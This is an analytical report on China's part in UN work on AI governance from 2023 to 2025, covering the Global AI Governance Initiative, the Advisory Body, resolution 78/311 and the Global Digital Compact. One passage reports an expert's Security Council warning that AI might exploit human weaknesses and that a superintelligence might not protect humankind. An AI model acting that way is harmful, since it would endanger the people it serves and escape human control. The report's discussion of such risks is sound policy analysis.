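# China in the United Nations' Work on AI Governance, 2023 to 2025

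## What did China bring to the UN's work on AI in 2023?

The United Nations (UN) began working seriously on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) in 2023. Over the next two years, this work led to an expert report, two General Assembly resolutions, a digital agreement among governments, a scientific panel and an annual conference. China took part throughout. In the first year, it brought a statement of principles, the Global AI Governance Initiative (the Initiative), which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. Two Chinese scholars joined the UN's new advisory body on AI that same month.

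Most of the negotiating happened in the General Assembly, where each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote. The Assembly's resolutions on AI are not legally binding, but it can use them to set up UN bodies, give tasks to the Secretary-General (the UN's chief official) and settle wording that diplomats reuse in later texts. It often adopts them by consensus, meaning that no state objects strongly enough to ask for a vote. The Security Council has fifteen members and can impose obligations on every state. China is one of the five members with a veto.

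Countries do much of their bargaining in the Assembly through blocs. The largest, the Group of 77 and China (G77 and China), includes more than 130 developing countries. China often aligns with the group but does not count itself a member, which is why the name lists it separately. The bloc's statements are joint positions, so a G77 demand is not in itself evidence of what China wanted.

The main UN steps of the period were these:

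- **18 July 2023:** the Security Council holds its first formal meeting on AI.
- **26 October 2023:** Secretary-General António Guterres announces the High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body).
- **21 December 2023:** the Advisory Body publishes its interim report.
- **March 2024:** the General Assembly adopts its first resolution on AI, which the United States proposed.
- **July 2024:** the Assembly adopts China's resolution on AI capacity-building, meaning help for countries to gain the skills and infrastructure to use and govern AI.
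- **19 September 2024:** the Advisory Body publishes its final report.
- **22 September 2024:** member states adopt the Global Digital Compact (the Compact), a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation and AI.
- **26 August 2025:** the Assembly establishes a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which Leila Minkara, of the UN's Washington office, traces to an Advisory Body recommendation. The same resolution creates an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance.
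- **25 September 2025:** the UN launches the Global Dialogue at a meeting in New York.

### The Security Council, July 2023

China set out most of its themes before it launched its Initiative. The verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023) contains the full speech by Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, who proposed five principles: ethics first, safety and controllability, fairness, openness, and peaceful use.

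On safety, he asked for systems to warn of risks and respond to them, for testing throughout an AI system's life cycle, and for humans to keep the ability to "press the pause button at critical moments". He wanted leading companies to avoid developing risky technologies that might have serious consequences. On fairness, he said that certain developed countries were seeking technological hegemony by building "exclusive small clubs" and maliciously obstructing the technological development of others. He also wanted each country to be free to regulate AI according to its own national conditions.

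Other delegations had different concerns. Jeffrey DeLaurentis, speaking for the United States, said that no member state should use AI to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people", and Japan's minister said that AI should not be a tool for rulers. Brazil's ambassador doubted that the Council was the right place to discuss AI and preferred the General Assembly for any structured, long-term discussion. Most of that discussion did take place in the General Assembly.

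Guterres, who spoke first, welcomed calls from some member states, which he did not name, for a new UN entity on AI. He mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the UN's climate science panel as models. He and those states were backing the idea of a UN institution for AI three months before the Initiative endorsed discussing one.

### The Initiative, clause by clause

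Xi announced the Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the third Belt and Road Forum, a Beijing summit for partners in China's overseas infrastructure programme. Five days later Zhang Jun sent the text to Guterres for circulation. *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (Zhang, 2023) includes an English version with three paragraphs of preamble and eleven of proposals. The UN published it as document A/78/565. Publication did not require any other government's agreement and gave the text no legal standing.

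The first proposal is a general one, that AI should raise human wellbeing and help with problems such as climate change. The second concerns sovereignty. Suppliers of AI products and services should respect the sovereignty of the countries they sell to and "strictly abide by their laws". States should also oppose the use of AI to manipulate opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another country's "social systems and social order". The part on suppliers would require a foreign chatbot sold in China to follow Chinese content rules. The part on states covers election interference, which worries many governments, but it is worded loosely enough to include political speech that a government merely dislikes.

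The third proposal is to develop AI in line with "relevant international laws" and to work jointly against its misuse by terrorists and organised crime. Under it, all countries, "especially major countries", should be prudent and responsible about military AI. This is softer than Zhang Jun's July speech, in which he said that autonomous machine killing must not occur, and the Initiative does not mention autonomous weapons.

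The fourth proposal responds to US export controls. The United States had tightened its controls on advanced chips for China on 17 October, the day before Xi spoke. Under the proposal, every country, whatever its size, strength or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI. China opposes drawing ideological lines or "forming exclusive groups" to hold other countries back, and it opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". The UN uses "unilateral coercive measures" for sanctions and similar restrictions that a state imposes without UN approval, and China applies the term to US limits on technology sales. The proposal also calls for sharing AI knowledge and releasing AI technologies to the public "under open-source terms". This appeals to countries that cannot build their own systems, and it also suits China,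 whose access to technology the United States is trying to restrict.

The fifth proposal contains most of the safety content. It includes a testing and assessment system based on levels of risk, with stricter or lighter management for each category. Under the proposal, developers should make AI more explainable and predictable, ensure that it "always remains under human control", and build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. The duty of control falls on "R&D entities", not governments, and the text does not specify who would check compliance. The tenth proposal, also on safety, encourages the use of AI to prevent AI risks.

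The sixth, seventh and eighth cover privacy and data security, discrimination, and ethical review. Much of this could appear in a Western list of AI principles, except that the Initiative never uses the phrase "human rights". It refers instead to "the rights and interests of humanity" and to the legitimate rights of various groups.

The ninth is about procedure: China wants wide participation, a gradual approach and decisions by consensus, with "full respect" for differences between national policies. Companies, researchers and civil society may take part, but "on this basis". In practice, a consensus rule gives a determined government considerable power to block decisions.

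The eleventh and last proposal calls for more representation and voice for developing countries, and for assistance to close gaps in AI and in the capacity to govern it. It also supports discussions "within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI", but doesn't specify functions, powers, a model or a date for the institution.

Sihao Huang, in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, a guest column for the newsletter ChinaTalk, argues that the Initiative combines two aims of Chinese policy. The first is to look like a responsible AI developer, which led to earlier Chinese papers full of standard ethics language. The second is to protect China's own interests, above all access to technology and control at home. He thinks the Initiative gives the second aim more weight than before. The July speech asked only for regulation suited to national conditions,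 while the October text makes sovereignty a separate principle. Huang is also certain whom the complaint about clubs is aimed at. His translation of the July speech even has "a certain developed country" in the singular, where the UN's English record has the plural.

Huang also notes that the announcement came two weeks before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. He adds that developing countries are a majority in the UN, unlike in the Group of Seven (G7) or the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), so by favouring the UN, China could court those countries and fight the chip controls at the same time. He still thinks the safety clauses on risk-based testing and human control are close enough to British, American and European proposals to support real cooperation on shared dangers.

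He notes that the official English text has "security" where earlier Chinese statements had "safety", and suggests that this may mark a turn to more practical concerns. Both words translate the same Chinese term, *ānquán*, so this is weak evidence. His observation about an earlier text is stronger. In 2021 China signed a declaration by UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, that called for an end to mass surveillance and that he says would have banned China's own practices. Endorsing a principle at the UN can commit a country to little. The column's editor makes a similar point about openness, noting that the call for open-source AI came soon after China's internet regulator had blocked Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models.

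Other governments could easily accept the safety clauses because they were already saying similar things. But accepting the language on exclusive groups and coercive measures would have meant siding with Beijing in its dispute with Washington. How that language fared in later UN negotiations is therefore the better test of Chinese influence.

### Two Chinese members of the Advisory Body

Eight days after Xi's announcement, Guterres presented the Advisory Body. Its terms of reference let him choose members from nominations by member states and from a public call for candidates. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, he picked 39 people from 33 countries out of more than 2,000 nominations, and all served in a personal capacity.

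The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists two Chinese nationals and three Americans. The count by nationality understates the American presence, because the members from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Hugging Face are listed under Zimbabwe, New Zealand, Albania and India. No member came from a Chinese company. Neither Chinese member held a leading post. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then a Spanish state secretary, and James Manyika of Google, and the co-rapporteurs were Ian Bremmer, an American political scientist, and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament.

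Zeng Yi is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where he directs a laboratory for brain-inspired AI and a centre for AI ethics and governance. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* also lists him on the board of China's National Governance Committee for the New Generation AI and on the AI committee of its national body for science and technology ethics. Zhang Linghan is a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law and writes on the regulation of algorithms. She was an expert member of a science and technology committee of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, served in a national group on AI ethics, and had contributed to legislative work. Such government ties were common on the Advisory Body, whose members included the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI and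 Singapore's chief AI officer.

Zeng had briefed the Security Council at the July meeting, three months before his appointment, and introduced his remarks as his "personal view". He told the Council that current AI systems, including generative AI, process information without understanding it, so nobody should trust them as responsible agents or let them replace human decisions. He said it was misleading for a chatbot to write "I think" when there is no "I" in the model. He wanted humans to control all AI-enabled weapons and make every final decision about nuclear weapons, and he opposed automating diplomacy.

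He then said both near-term and long-term AI carry a risk of human extinction. He argued that near-term AI might exploit human weaknesses, that people have found no protection against this, and that a system doing so would not even know what "humans, death and life" mean. In the long term, he said, people have given a superintelligence no practical reason to protect humankind, and the solution may take decades to find. He suggested a Security Council working group on AI for peace and security.

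These were not fringe views among AI researchers. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records that Zeng signed both the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, and names him as one of the leaders of China's AI safety institute. MIRI, a research and advocacy group that warns of extinction from superhuman AI, compiled the memo to show that China is willing to coordinate. The memo quotes Zeng alongside Chinese leaders, but their positions differed somewhat. In July, Zhang Jun thanked Zeng for his insights and spoke of risks beyond human control, but neither he nor the Initiative mentioned extinction.

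Zhang Linghan stayed closer to the government's themes. Her interview with the state-run Global Times, *Seeking AI cooperation within consensus* (2023), was published on 9 November, a week after the Bletchley summit. She argued that US chip controls might slow China for a short time but would ultimately push it to speed up its own research. A recent White House order and Chinese rules both provided for watermarks on AI-generated content and advance assessments by companies, and she thought the best course was to cooperate where consensus already existed. Asked why Chinese experts talked less about the dangers of advanced AI, she replied that China was still a follower in the industry, though its laws had always stressed security.

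She was more guarded about institutions. She said it was "still too early" to talk about what kind of international regulator countries could build, although mechanisms under the UN were the most likely to win consensus. The newspaper also reported that she felt honoured to "represent China", which is in tension with the rule on personal capacity. That phrase is the reporter's paraphrase, and it does not show that she took instructions.

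No known public record shows who wrote which parts of the two reports by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. The final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), describes itself as a "majority consensus" that no member has to endorse on every point. A passage that resembles Chinese policy may have come from Zeng or Zhang, from another member, or from consultations that drew more than 250 written submissions.

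### What the Advisory Body recommended

The interim report, as the United Nations' *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023) summarised it, proposed seven functions for international governance, from scanning the horizon for risks to collaborating on data, computing capacity and talent. The final report turned to institutions and made seven recommendations:

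1. An independent scientific panel on AI, with an annual report on capabilities, opportunities and risks.
2. A policy dialogue, twice a year, among governments and other stakeholders.
3. An exchange where standards bodies, companies and civil society would compare technical standards and find gaps.
4. A network of training centres to build AI capacity.
5. A global fund to give poorer countries access to computing power, data and models. The report put the need for AI capacity at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including contributions in kind.
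6. A framework of common principles for AI training data.
7. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the rest.

Part of the case for all this is the Advisory Body's count of which countries were party to seven AI initiatives from outside the UN: the OECD's and the Group of 20's AI principles, the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention, declarations by the Global Partnership on AI and by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Only the seven G7 members were party to all of them, and 118 countries were party to none. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in the Western group.

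The figure fits the Initiative's complaint about exclusive groups very well, but it measures only who endorsed a text, not who influenced it. Four of the seven items come from the G7, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the Global Partnership, where rich democracies predominate, and the sample leaves out regional and UN agreements. China offered to speak for the 118 countries that had no part in any of the seven, but it was not one of them. It belongs to the Group of 20 and signed the Bletchley Declaration, so it was party to at least two.

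The report and the Initiative differ on human rights. The Advisory Body wrote that human rights "must be at the centre of AI governance". It also found that the principle of anchoring governance in the UN Charter and human rights law received the strongest support in its consultations, including from governments.

They also seem to differ on an international agency, though less than first appears. The Advisory Body's terms of reference allowed it to make detailed recommendations for an agency, but it chose not to recommend establishing one for now. It reported that its consultations had not justified a body with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement, and that member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. It did not name those states, so China may or may not have been among them. It described developments that might change its assessment, such as the prospect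 of uncontrollable systems or signs of superintelligence, and listed what an agency could then do, including investigating incidents and verifying that states keep their obligations.

Though its wording sounds bolder, the Initiative's last clause supports only discussion of an institution "to govern AI", and the Advisory Body held that discussion in more detail than China ever offered. A strong agency would also be hard to reconcile with the rest of China's text, which asks for consensus, gradual steps and respect for national differences, because inspectors with real powers would have to look inside Chinese laboratories. Zeng later told the state broadcaster, in CGTN's *Expert*, that nobody should expect one platform to solve every problem, and that the UN's role was to inspire other organisations. The Advisory Body left any decision to begin a formal process to member states, which by then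 were already negotiating AI texts in the General Assembly.

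## How did China's 2024 resolution on AI capacity-building change before it was adopted?

The General Assembly's first resolution on AI, resolution 78/265, came from the United States and was adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*, governments resolved to bridge AI divides between and within countries and to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. The resolution also calls on states and others to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law, in a clause quoted by IISD, a sustainable development institute.

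China decided to co-sponsor the resolution at the last minute, according to Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024). Axios' *Scoop* reports that the US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, had worked since December to secure China's co-sponsorship. Diplomats told Axios that the United States had accepted comments and changes from 120 countries. At the request of developing countries, the United States added language saying that AI threatens jobs and that fair access depends on electricity and broadband.

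Two months later China was circulating its own draft. Its new ambassador, Fu Cong, later told reporters why, as ABC News reported in *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. He said that the American resolution was "more general" while China's was about capacity-building, and that the gap between North and South was widening. He said China also wanted to highlight the UN's role as the most inclusive forum.

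This explains only part of it, because the March resolution already dealt with the divide between rich and poor countries. A State Department spokesperson made that point to Lynch (2024) in *At UN, China seeks greater state control over internet*, an article for the development news site Devex. Fernando Marani of New York University told Lynch that China saw the UN as a chance to offset the North's power over global rules, and needed to champion the global South to do so. China may have had another motive, since its draft contained the language on sovereignty and sanctions from its Initiative of the previous October.

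### The draft of May 2024

Lynch saw the draft and quoted parts of it on 21 May. One clause, on companies respecting the sovereignty and laws of the countries they supply, followed the Initiative almost word for word. The draft did not mention human rights, although China had just co-sponsored a resolution that mentioned them many times.

American and European delegates called the draft "unbalanced" because it did not stress the defence of human rights. The United States also said it would oppose any language challenging its right to impose sanctions, and it did not want the UN to have a central role in internet governance. Many other delegations were irritated with both China and the United States because they thought the rival resolutions prejudged the talks then under way on the Global Digital Compact. China assured them that its text would complement those talks.

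China had hoped to bring the resolution to the Assembly in late May, but negotiations continued into June. Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024), a report by China's state news agency, counts four rounds of consultations with member states. The draft that the UN printed on 25 June, the UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024), already has the wording that the Assembly adopted on 1 July. The points that Lynch reported therefore changed in about five weeks of closed negotiations. Nobody has published a record of who asked for which change, though several changes directly address the American and European objections.

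The table compares Lynch's report of the May draft with the final text, UN General Assembly resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024).

| Subject | Draft, May 2024 | Resolution 78/311, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | No mention | Five mentions, two of them in the titles of other UN documents |
| Sovereignty | "Sovereign equality" and "non-interference in internal affairs" apply to AI; companies respect the laws of the states they supply | Neither phrase, and no such duty for companies; help should fit "national needs, policies and priorities" |
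| Sanctions | "Deep concern" about "unilateral coercive measures"; states should refrain from unilateral economic, financial or trade measures that could hinder AI | "Concern" that "actions inconsistent with international law" and the UN Charter could hinder AI |
| Role of the UN | A "central role" in shaping a cooperation framework for AI capacity-building | An "important role" in AI capacity-building; a "central and coordinating role" in development cooperation |
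| Open-source AI | States should "scale up the use" of it | States should consider "the benefits and risks" when scaling it up |
| State of AI development | "Extremely unbalanced" | Divides "continue to widen" |

### What the changes meant

On human rights, the Western delegations got most of what they wanted. Under paragraph 2, states should build AI into their national plans "in full respect, promotion and protection of human rights", and under paragraph 3, human rights and fundamental freedoms "must be respected". The resolution is still weaker than the American one, resolution 78/265, because it has no call to stop using systems that violate human rights law. But it reaffirms 78/265 as a whole, so China could not easily present its own text as a replacement.

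The sanctions language is a compromise that China and the United States could each read in their own way. China considers unilateral coercive measures a breach of international law, so in its reading the phrase "actions inconsistent with international law" covers American chip controls. The United States considers those controls lawful and therefore not covered. The phrase is in the preamble, where the Assembly gives its reasons for acting. In the numbered paragraphs, which contain its requests, the Assembly does not ask anyone to refrain from trade or financial measures. It does ask states in paragraph 4 to "lift obstacles", and China could try to argue that these include export controls, but the examples given are access to infrastructure, knowledge and skills.

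China lost more on sovereignty. The clause about companies was removed entirely, and governments could have cited it when a foreign AI supplier resisted their content rules. Chinese diplomats can still cite the resolution's reaffirmation of the UN Charter, which is based on the sovereign equality of states, but the clause would have had more practical effect. The phrase about national needs and priorities applies to how donors should give assistance, which is much less contentious.

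The adopted resolution kept the word "central" but applied it to the UN's role in international development cooperation (paragraph 12), where the UN has run programmes for decades. The draft's single cooperation framework became "voluntary and transparent cooperation frameworks or initiatives". This wording gave the UN less authority than China had proposed, but it also suited China because a Chinese programme could now count as one of those initiatives.

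Developing countries wanted access to technology, but the final text mentions technology transfer only twice, each time "on mutually agreed terms". No government can therefore use the resolution to demand a chip or a model that a company, or the company's own government, does not want to hand over. A passage on equal opportunities in AI adds respect for intellectual property rights. The references to open-source AI are followed by "among other methods and business models", so the Assembly did not favour open models over the closed ones that most leading American companies sell.

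China's best result was probably paragraph 6, which calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. Fu used it against the United States on the day of adoption. Ten days earlier, the US Treasury had proposed rules to ban some American investments in Chinese technologies, including AI, and to require notification of others. Arab News reported that Fu called these rules "sanctions", said they did not foster an inclusive business environment, and urged Washington to reverse them.

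The paragraph gives him little more than a talking point. It does not define discrimination or mention investment controls, and it calls for action by "the international community" rather than by a specific government. Other countries could also cite it against China, which had blocked Hugging Face.

The preamble limits the resolution to "the non-military domain", so it places no restraint on either country's armed forces. Lynch does not report whether the May draft had the same limit. Fu told reporters that the military side was also very important. He said China was taking part in talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons and broadly supported a plan by some countries for a separate Assembly resolution on military AI.

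### Sponsors and rival accounts of the result

The printed draft had 28 sponsors, none of them Western. They included Cuba, Iran, Syria and Venezuela, as well as Indonesia, Nigeria, Kazakhstan and Zambia. Another 115 countries had joined by the time of adoption, among them the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Russia and Ukraine, bringing the total to 143, according to the UN General Assembly's library record. India, Mexico and Argentina did not sponsor the resolution, but they did not block it. The American resolution in March had 123 co-sponsors, according to ABC News.

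China's impressive total of sponsors measures support for the rewritten text, because every Western sponsor signed on after the references to sovereignty and coercive measures had been removed. The total also doesn't show how a vote would have gone. Xinhua wrote of "over 140 countries saying yes", but it was counting sponsors. The United Nations' *Worried about Increasing Extreme Violence Worldwide* records that the Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote.

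Fu called the resolution "great and far-reaching" and thanked the United States for its positive role. Xinhua wrongly wrote that it "fully embodies the core principles" of the Initiative. The resolution includes the Initiative's support for developing countries, more representation for them, and a qualified form of openness. It leaves out the Initiative's clauses on suppliers' obedience to local law, exclusive groups and coercive measures. It also omits permanent human control of AI and discussion of an international institution to govern it, two points less obviously directed at Washington.

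Fu described the UN's role more exactly than Xinhua did. Razdan's *China-led resolution on artificial intelligence passes in United Nations General Assembly* quotes him as saying that China wanted to "emphasize the important role that the UN could play". The resolution also calls the UN's role in AI capacity-building "important".

Nate Evans, the US mission's spokesperson, said that the Chinese resolution was in line with the vision the United States had set out in March, according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*. The wording mostly supports this. The first numbered paragraph repeats the March pledge to bridge AI divides between and within countries, and the preamble uses the American phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy". But the United States is unlikely to have written paragraph 6 itself, and the sentence about actions inconsistent with international law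 came from a Chinese complaint about American policy.

Razdan, writing in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, called the outcome a diplomatic win for Beijing, while Bloomberg called the resolution largely symbolic. Both descriptions are fair. China gave up most of the language that would have committed other countries to its side in the technology dispute, and in return it got American and European sponsorship for a Chinese resolution on the subject many developing countries cared about most.

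### What China did next

China quickly attached its own programmes to the resolution. On 25 September 2024, it held a high-level meeting with Zambia during the Assembly's annual gathering of leaders, where its foreign minister announced an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. Wang (2024), in *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, divided the plan into five areas: infrastructure, industrial uses of AI, training, data, and safety. On most of them, he said only that China was "ready to" cooperate. The only target with a number and a date was to hold ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025.

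Wang also proposed a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building. At the UN, a group of friends is an informal circle of states that share an interest in a subject, and it cannot make decisions for the Assembly. China and Zambia launched this one in New York on 3 December 2024. China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation* reported that representatives of more than 80 other countries attended, including the United States, Britain and France. Attending the meeting did not make a country a member of the group.

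Chinese officials have since given several figures for training:

- **September 2024:** Wang said that the government and the UN Secretariat had jointly held a first workshop in Shanghai, with nearly 40 countries taking part.
- **May 2025:** Fu (2025), in *Opening Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, counted two seminars, in Shanghai and Beijing, with over 180 participants from more than 40 countries. China and Zambia had also sent questionnaires to UN members about what they wanted from the Group.
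- **May 2026:** Fu (2026), in *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, credited the Group with four open meetings and three workshops in China, with nearly 200 representatives of member states.

These figures are hard to compare with the target of ten, which was for China as a whole. Fu's later count was for the Group and may leave out courses run by other Chinese ministries. Still, no official total in these speeches comes close to ten. The attendance figures are also hard to reconcile. If the two seminars of 2025 are among the three workshops of 2026, the third can have added only a handful of people, unless Fu counted participants in one speech and government representatives in the other.

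Independent sources confirm that the meetings took place but give much less detail about the training. Two UN Web TV listings, *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence* and *The first meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation*, name China and Zambia as hosts and refer to resolution 78/311. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports that high-level representatives of over 80 countries and organisations attended the September meeting. Lingua Sinica's *China and Zambia Co-Host Inaugural Meeting of Group of Friends* gives a figure of more than 80 countries for the December launch, which matches the official count and may come from it.

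The attendance figures for later meetings come from Chinese sources. The China Association for Science and Technology's *UN Hosts Meeting on AI Capacity-Building Cooperation, Co-sponsored by China and Zambia* reports over 100 people from more than 70 countries and organisations in May 2025. A year later, Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026) reports more than 120 people from over 50. It also lists the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, as a speaker, so the UN Secretariat still took the Group seriously enough to send a senior official. None of these accounts shows what participants learned, or whether any country gained computing power, data or a working AI system as a result.

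In September 2025 China presented another programme, the AI Plus International Cooperation Initiative, at a meeting on its wider Global Development Initiative. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (2025) links the programme to the UN's development goals and calls for integrating AI deeply into economic and social life. Much of this continued the Action Plan, which already had an "AI Plus" section on industry. In May 2026 Fu listed five areas for joint work under the initiative: public well-being, technological progress, industry, culture and the training of talent. He gave no results, but announced a workshop to be held later that month in Zhejiang province with the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, for countries in Africa and the Asia-Pacific.

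In paragraph 15 of the resolution, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to report on developing countries' particular difficulties with AI capacity-building, and to recommend solutions, at its session that ran from September 2025 to September 2026. He had to do this "within existing resources, processes and documents", which meant he would get no new money and could include his response in another report. No known UN document is labelled as that response.

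The most closely related document is the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a report the Secretary-General submitted under resolution 79/1, the Pact for the Future, which has the Global Digital Compact as an annex. Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reported him saying in July 2026 that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-backed network on AI capacity-building. He had not yet presented his recommendations for a global fund to help pay for such work.

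## What did China seek in the Global Digital Compact, and what did it get?

While diplomats were rewriting China's resolution on AI capacity-building, the same governments were also negotiating the Global Digital Compact, a much broader text that covers internet access, the digital economy, online safety and human rights, data, and AI. The Compact is an annex to the Pact for the Future, a non-binding programme of 56 actions on subjects from peace to UN reform. Member states adopted both on 22 September 2024 at the Summit of the Future in New York.

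Ambassadors Anna-Karin Eneström of Sweden and Chola Milambo of Zambia chaired the talks on the Compact and wrote the drafts. They presented the first, called the zero draft, on 5 April 2024, asked for written proposals by 18 April, and issued revisions in May, in June and later in the summer. Most of what is publicly known about China's amendments comes from Lynch, who saw a 76-page compilation of governments' proposals. Lynch wrongly names Rwanda instead of Zambia as a co-chair.

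### The position paper of May 2023

China had set out its position a year earlier in *China's Positions on Global Digital Governance* (2023), a paper by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Much of its AI section reappeared five months later in Xi's Initiative. In the paper, China also called for stable global supply chains and for the UN to lead in making digital rules.

The ministry wanted governments to write internet rules together under the UN and to share the management of "basic Internet resources". Companies, engineers and civil groups could play a part "commensurate with their roles and responsibilities". The United States and its allies preferred multistakeholder governance, in which those groups take part alongside governments. The ministry's paper also claimed that each state has a right to regulate online information that threatens public order or national security.

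### The amendments of spring 2024

Several of China's amendments copied the paper almost word for word. They called economic development the "primary and basic human right". Under the amendments, states were to refrain from "politicizing human rights issues" and from using online rights as an excuse to interfere in other countries' affairs or challenge their "judicial sovereignty".

The clause on sanctions became slightly stronger. The 2023 paper opposed the abuse of unilateral coercive measures that damage other countries' digital economies "or pose" a systemic violation of human rights. The amendment changed "or pose" to "which poses", making the abuse of such measures a human rights violation by definition.

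China's most contentious amendment concerned security. Under the zero draft, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, states "must urgently eliminate and prevent" harms including hate speech, disinformation and cybercrime. China's amendment used the same verbs but added information that "endangers national security" and the promotion of terrorism, separatism and extremism. Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch told Lynch that security matters and that people need secure communications to exercise their rights, but that governments should not be allowed to use security as "a pretext for violations of human rights". Her worry was reasonable because the amendment, as Lynch quotes it, lets each government decide what endangers its security. Lynch adds that China had used similar language to justify mass abuses against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority.

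China also wanted to remove a planned UN Digital Human Rights Advisory Service from the compact. The service would give governments and companies practical guidance on request. Cuba, Egypt, Iran, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Syria proposed the same deletion, as did Japan, whose politics were very different. At the April meeting, Japan asked governments to use existing institutions before creating new ones and mentioned the UN's shortage of cash, according to the machine-generated transcript in Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* (2024). Opposing the service was therefore not always a sign of hostility to human rights. The United States was open to creating the service.

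China defended its approach on grounds of fairness. It argued that rich countries and their firms profit from the existing rules, while poorer countries have little say and depend on foreign technology. Kenton Thibaut, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told Lynch that, in China's argument, the United States wants to preserve its technological dominance and will not share the benefits, whereas China stresses inclusion.

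Part of this complaint had support well beyond China. In April the European Union asked for stronger language on the concentration of power in the digital economy. The May draft, in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024), added a principle that inclusion requires "tackling existing concentrations of technological capacity and market power". But unfair access to technology is not a reason for the security clause or for deleting the advisory service, because neither change would have brought a developing country any technology.

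### What the G77 and China asked for jointly

The bloc's joint demands overlapped with China's but were milder on rights. Uganda's deputy ambassador delivered the G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2024) on 12 February. He asked for a "leading role" for the UN in AI governance, technology transfer on favourable terms and an end to technological monopoly. He also wanted states to refrain from unilateral economic, financial or trade measures. He wanted the Compact to confirm each state's sovereign right to set national rules for internet use, though "in conformity with international law", and he accepted a multistakeholder approach to the internet within a UN-backed system.

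On 29 February the G77 asked for the "protection and promotion of human rights, including the right to development", but it did not ask for development to rank first.

On technology transfer, the bloc got only one of the two changes it wanted. In April it called the qualifiers "voluntary" and "on mutually agreed terms" unacceptable. The May draft dropped "voluntary" but used "on mutually agreed terms" three times in the section on access to technology, up from once in the zero draft.

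### What survived

The table compares China's main requests with the adopted Compact, which is in the UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024). Lynch names no other supporters of the first three requests, though China may have had some.

| China's request | Other known backers | Adopted Compact |
|---|---|---|
| Development as the "primary and basic human right" | None named; the G77 asked for a mention of the right to development | Right to development listed among other rights, without priority |
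| No "politicizing" of human rights | None named | Absent |
| Action against information that "endangers national security" | None named | Absent |
| Restraint on "unilateral coercive measures" | G77 | The term does not appear |
| No digital human rights advisory service | Cuba, Egypt, Iran, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Syria; also Japan | Service kept, with limited funding |
| UN as the "main channel" for AI governance | G77 ("leading role") | An "important role" for the UN |

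The Compact is close to the Western position on human rights. Under its text, all human rights, including civil and political rights, "must be respected, protected and promoted online and offline", and states promise to refrain from internet shutdowns. The right to development was missing from the zero draft and was added in May, after both China and the G77 had asked for it, so its inclusion can't be credited to China alone. The European Union later stated for the record that it interprets this as a right of individuals.

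Each draft weakened the commitment to the advisory service. In April the facilitators wanted the Secretary-General to propose it to the Assembly. In May governments would "support" it through voluntary resources. By late June, in the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), they would only "take note" of the UN human rights office's efforts to provide it within existing resources. The service remained in the adopted text, though CIVICUS Lens' *The Global Digital Compact could have been stronger on human rights*, published by a civil society alliance, notes that it was limited to voluntary funding. China's side failed to get the service deleted but got a weaker one. Japan's concern about money may have mattered as much as China's objections.

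The June draft's internet clause reaffirmed "multilateral and multistakeholder approaches", adding "multilateral", the word China prefers for governance by states. The adopted text instead says that internet governance must remain "global and multi-stakeholder in nature". China can still cite the Compact's support for the outcomes of the UN's 2003 and 2005 summits on the information society, since the 2005 text says that internet management should be "multilateral, transparent and democratic".

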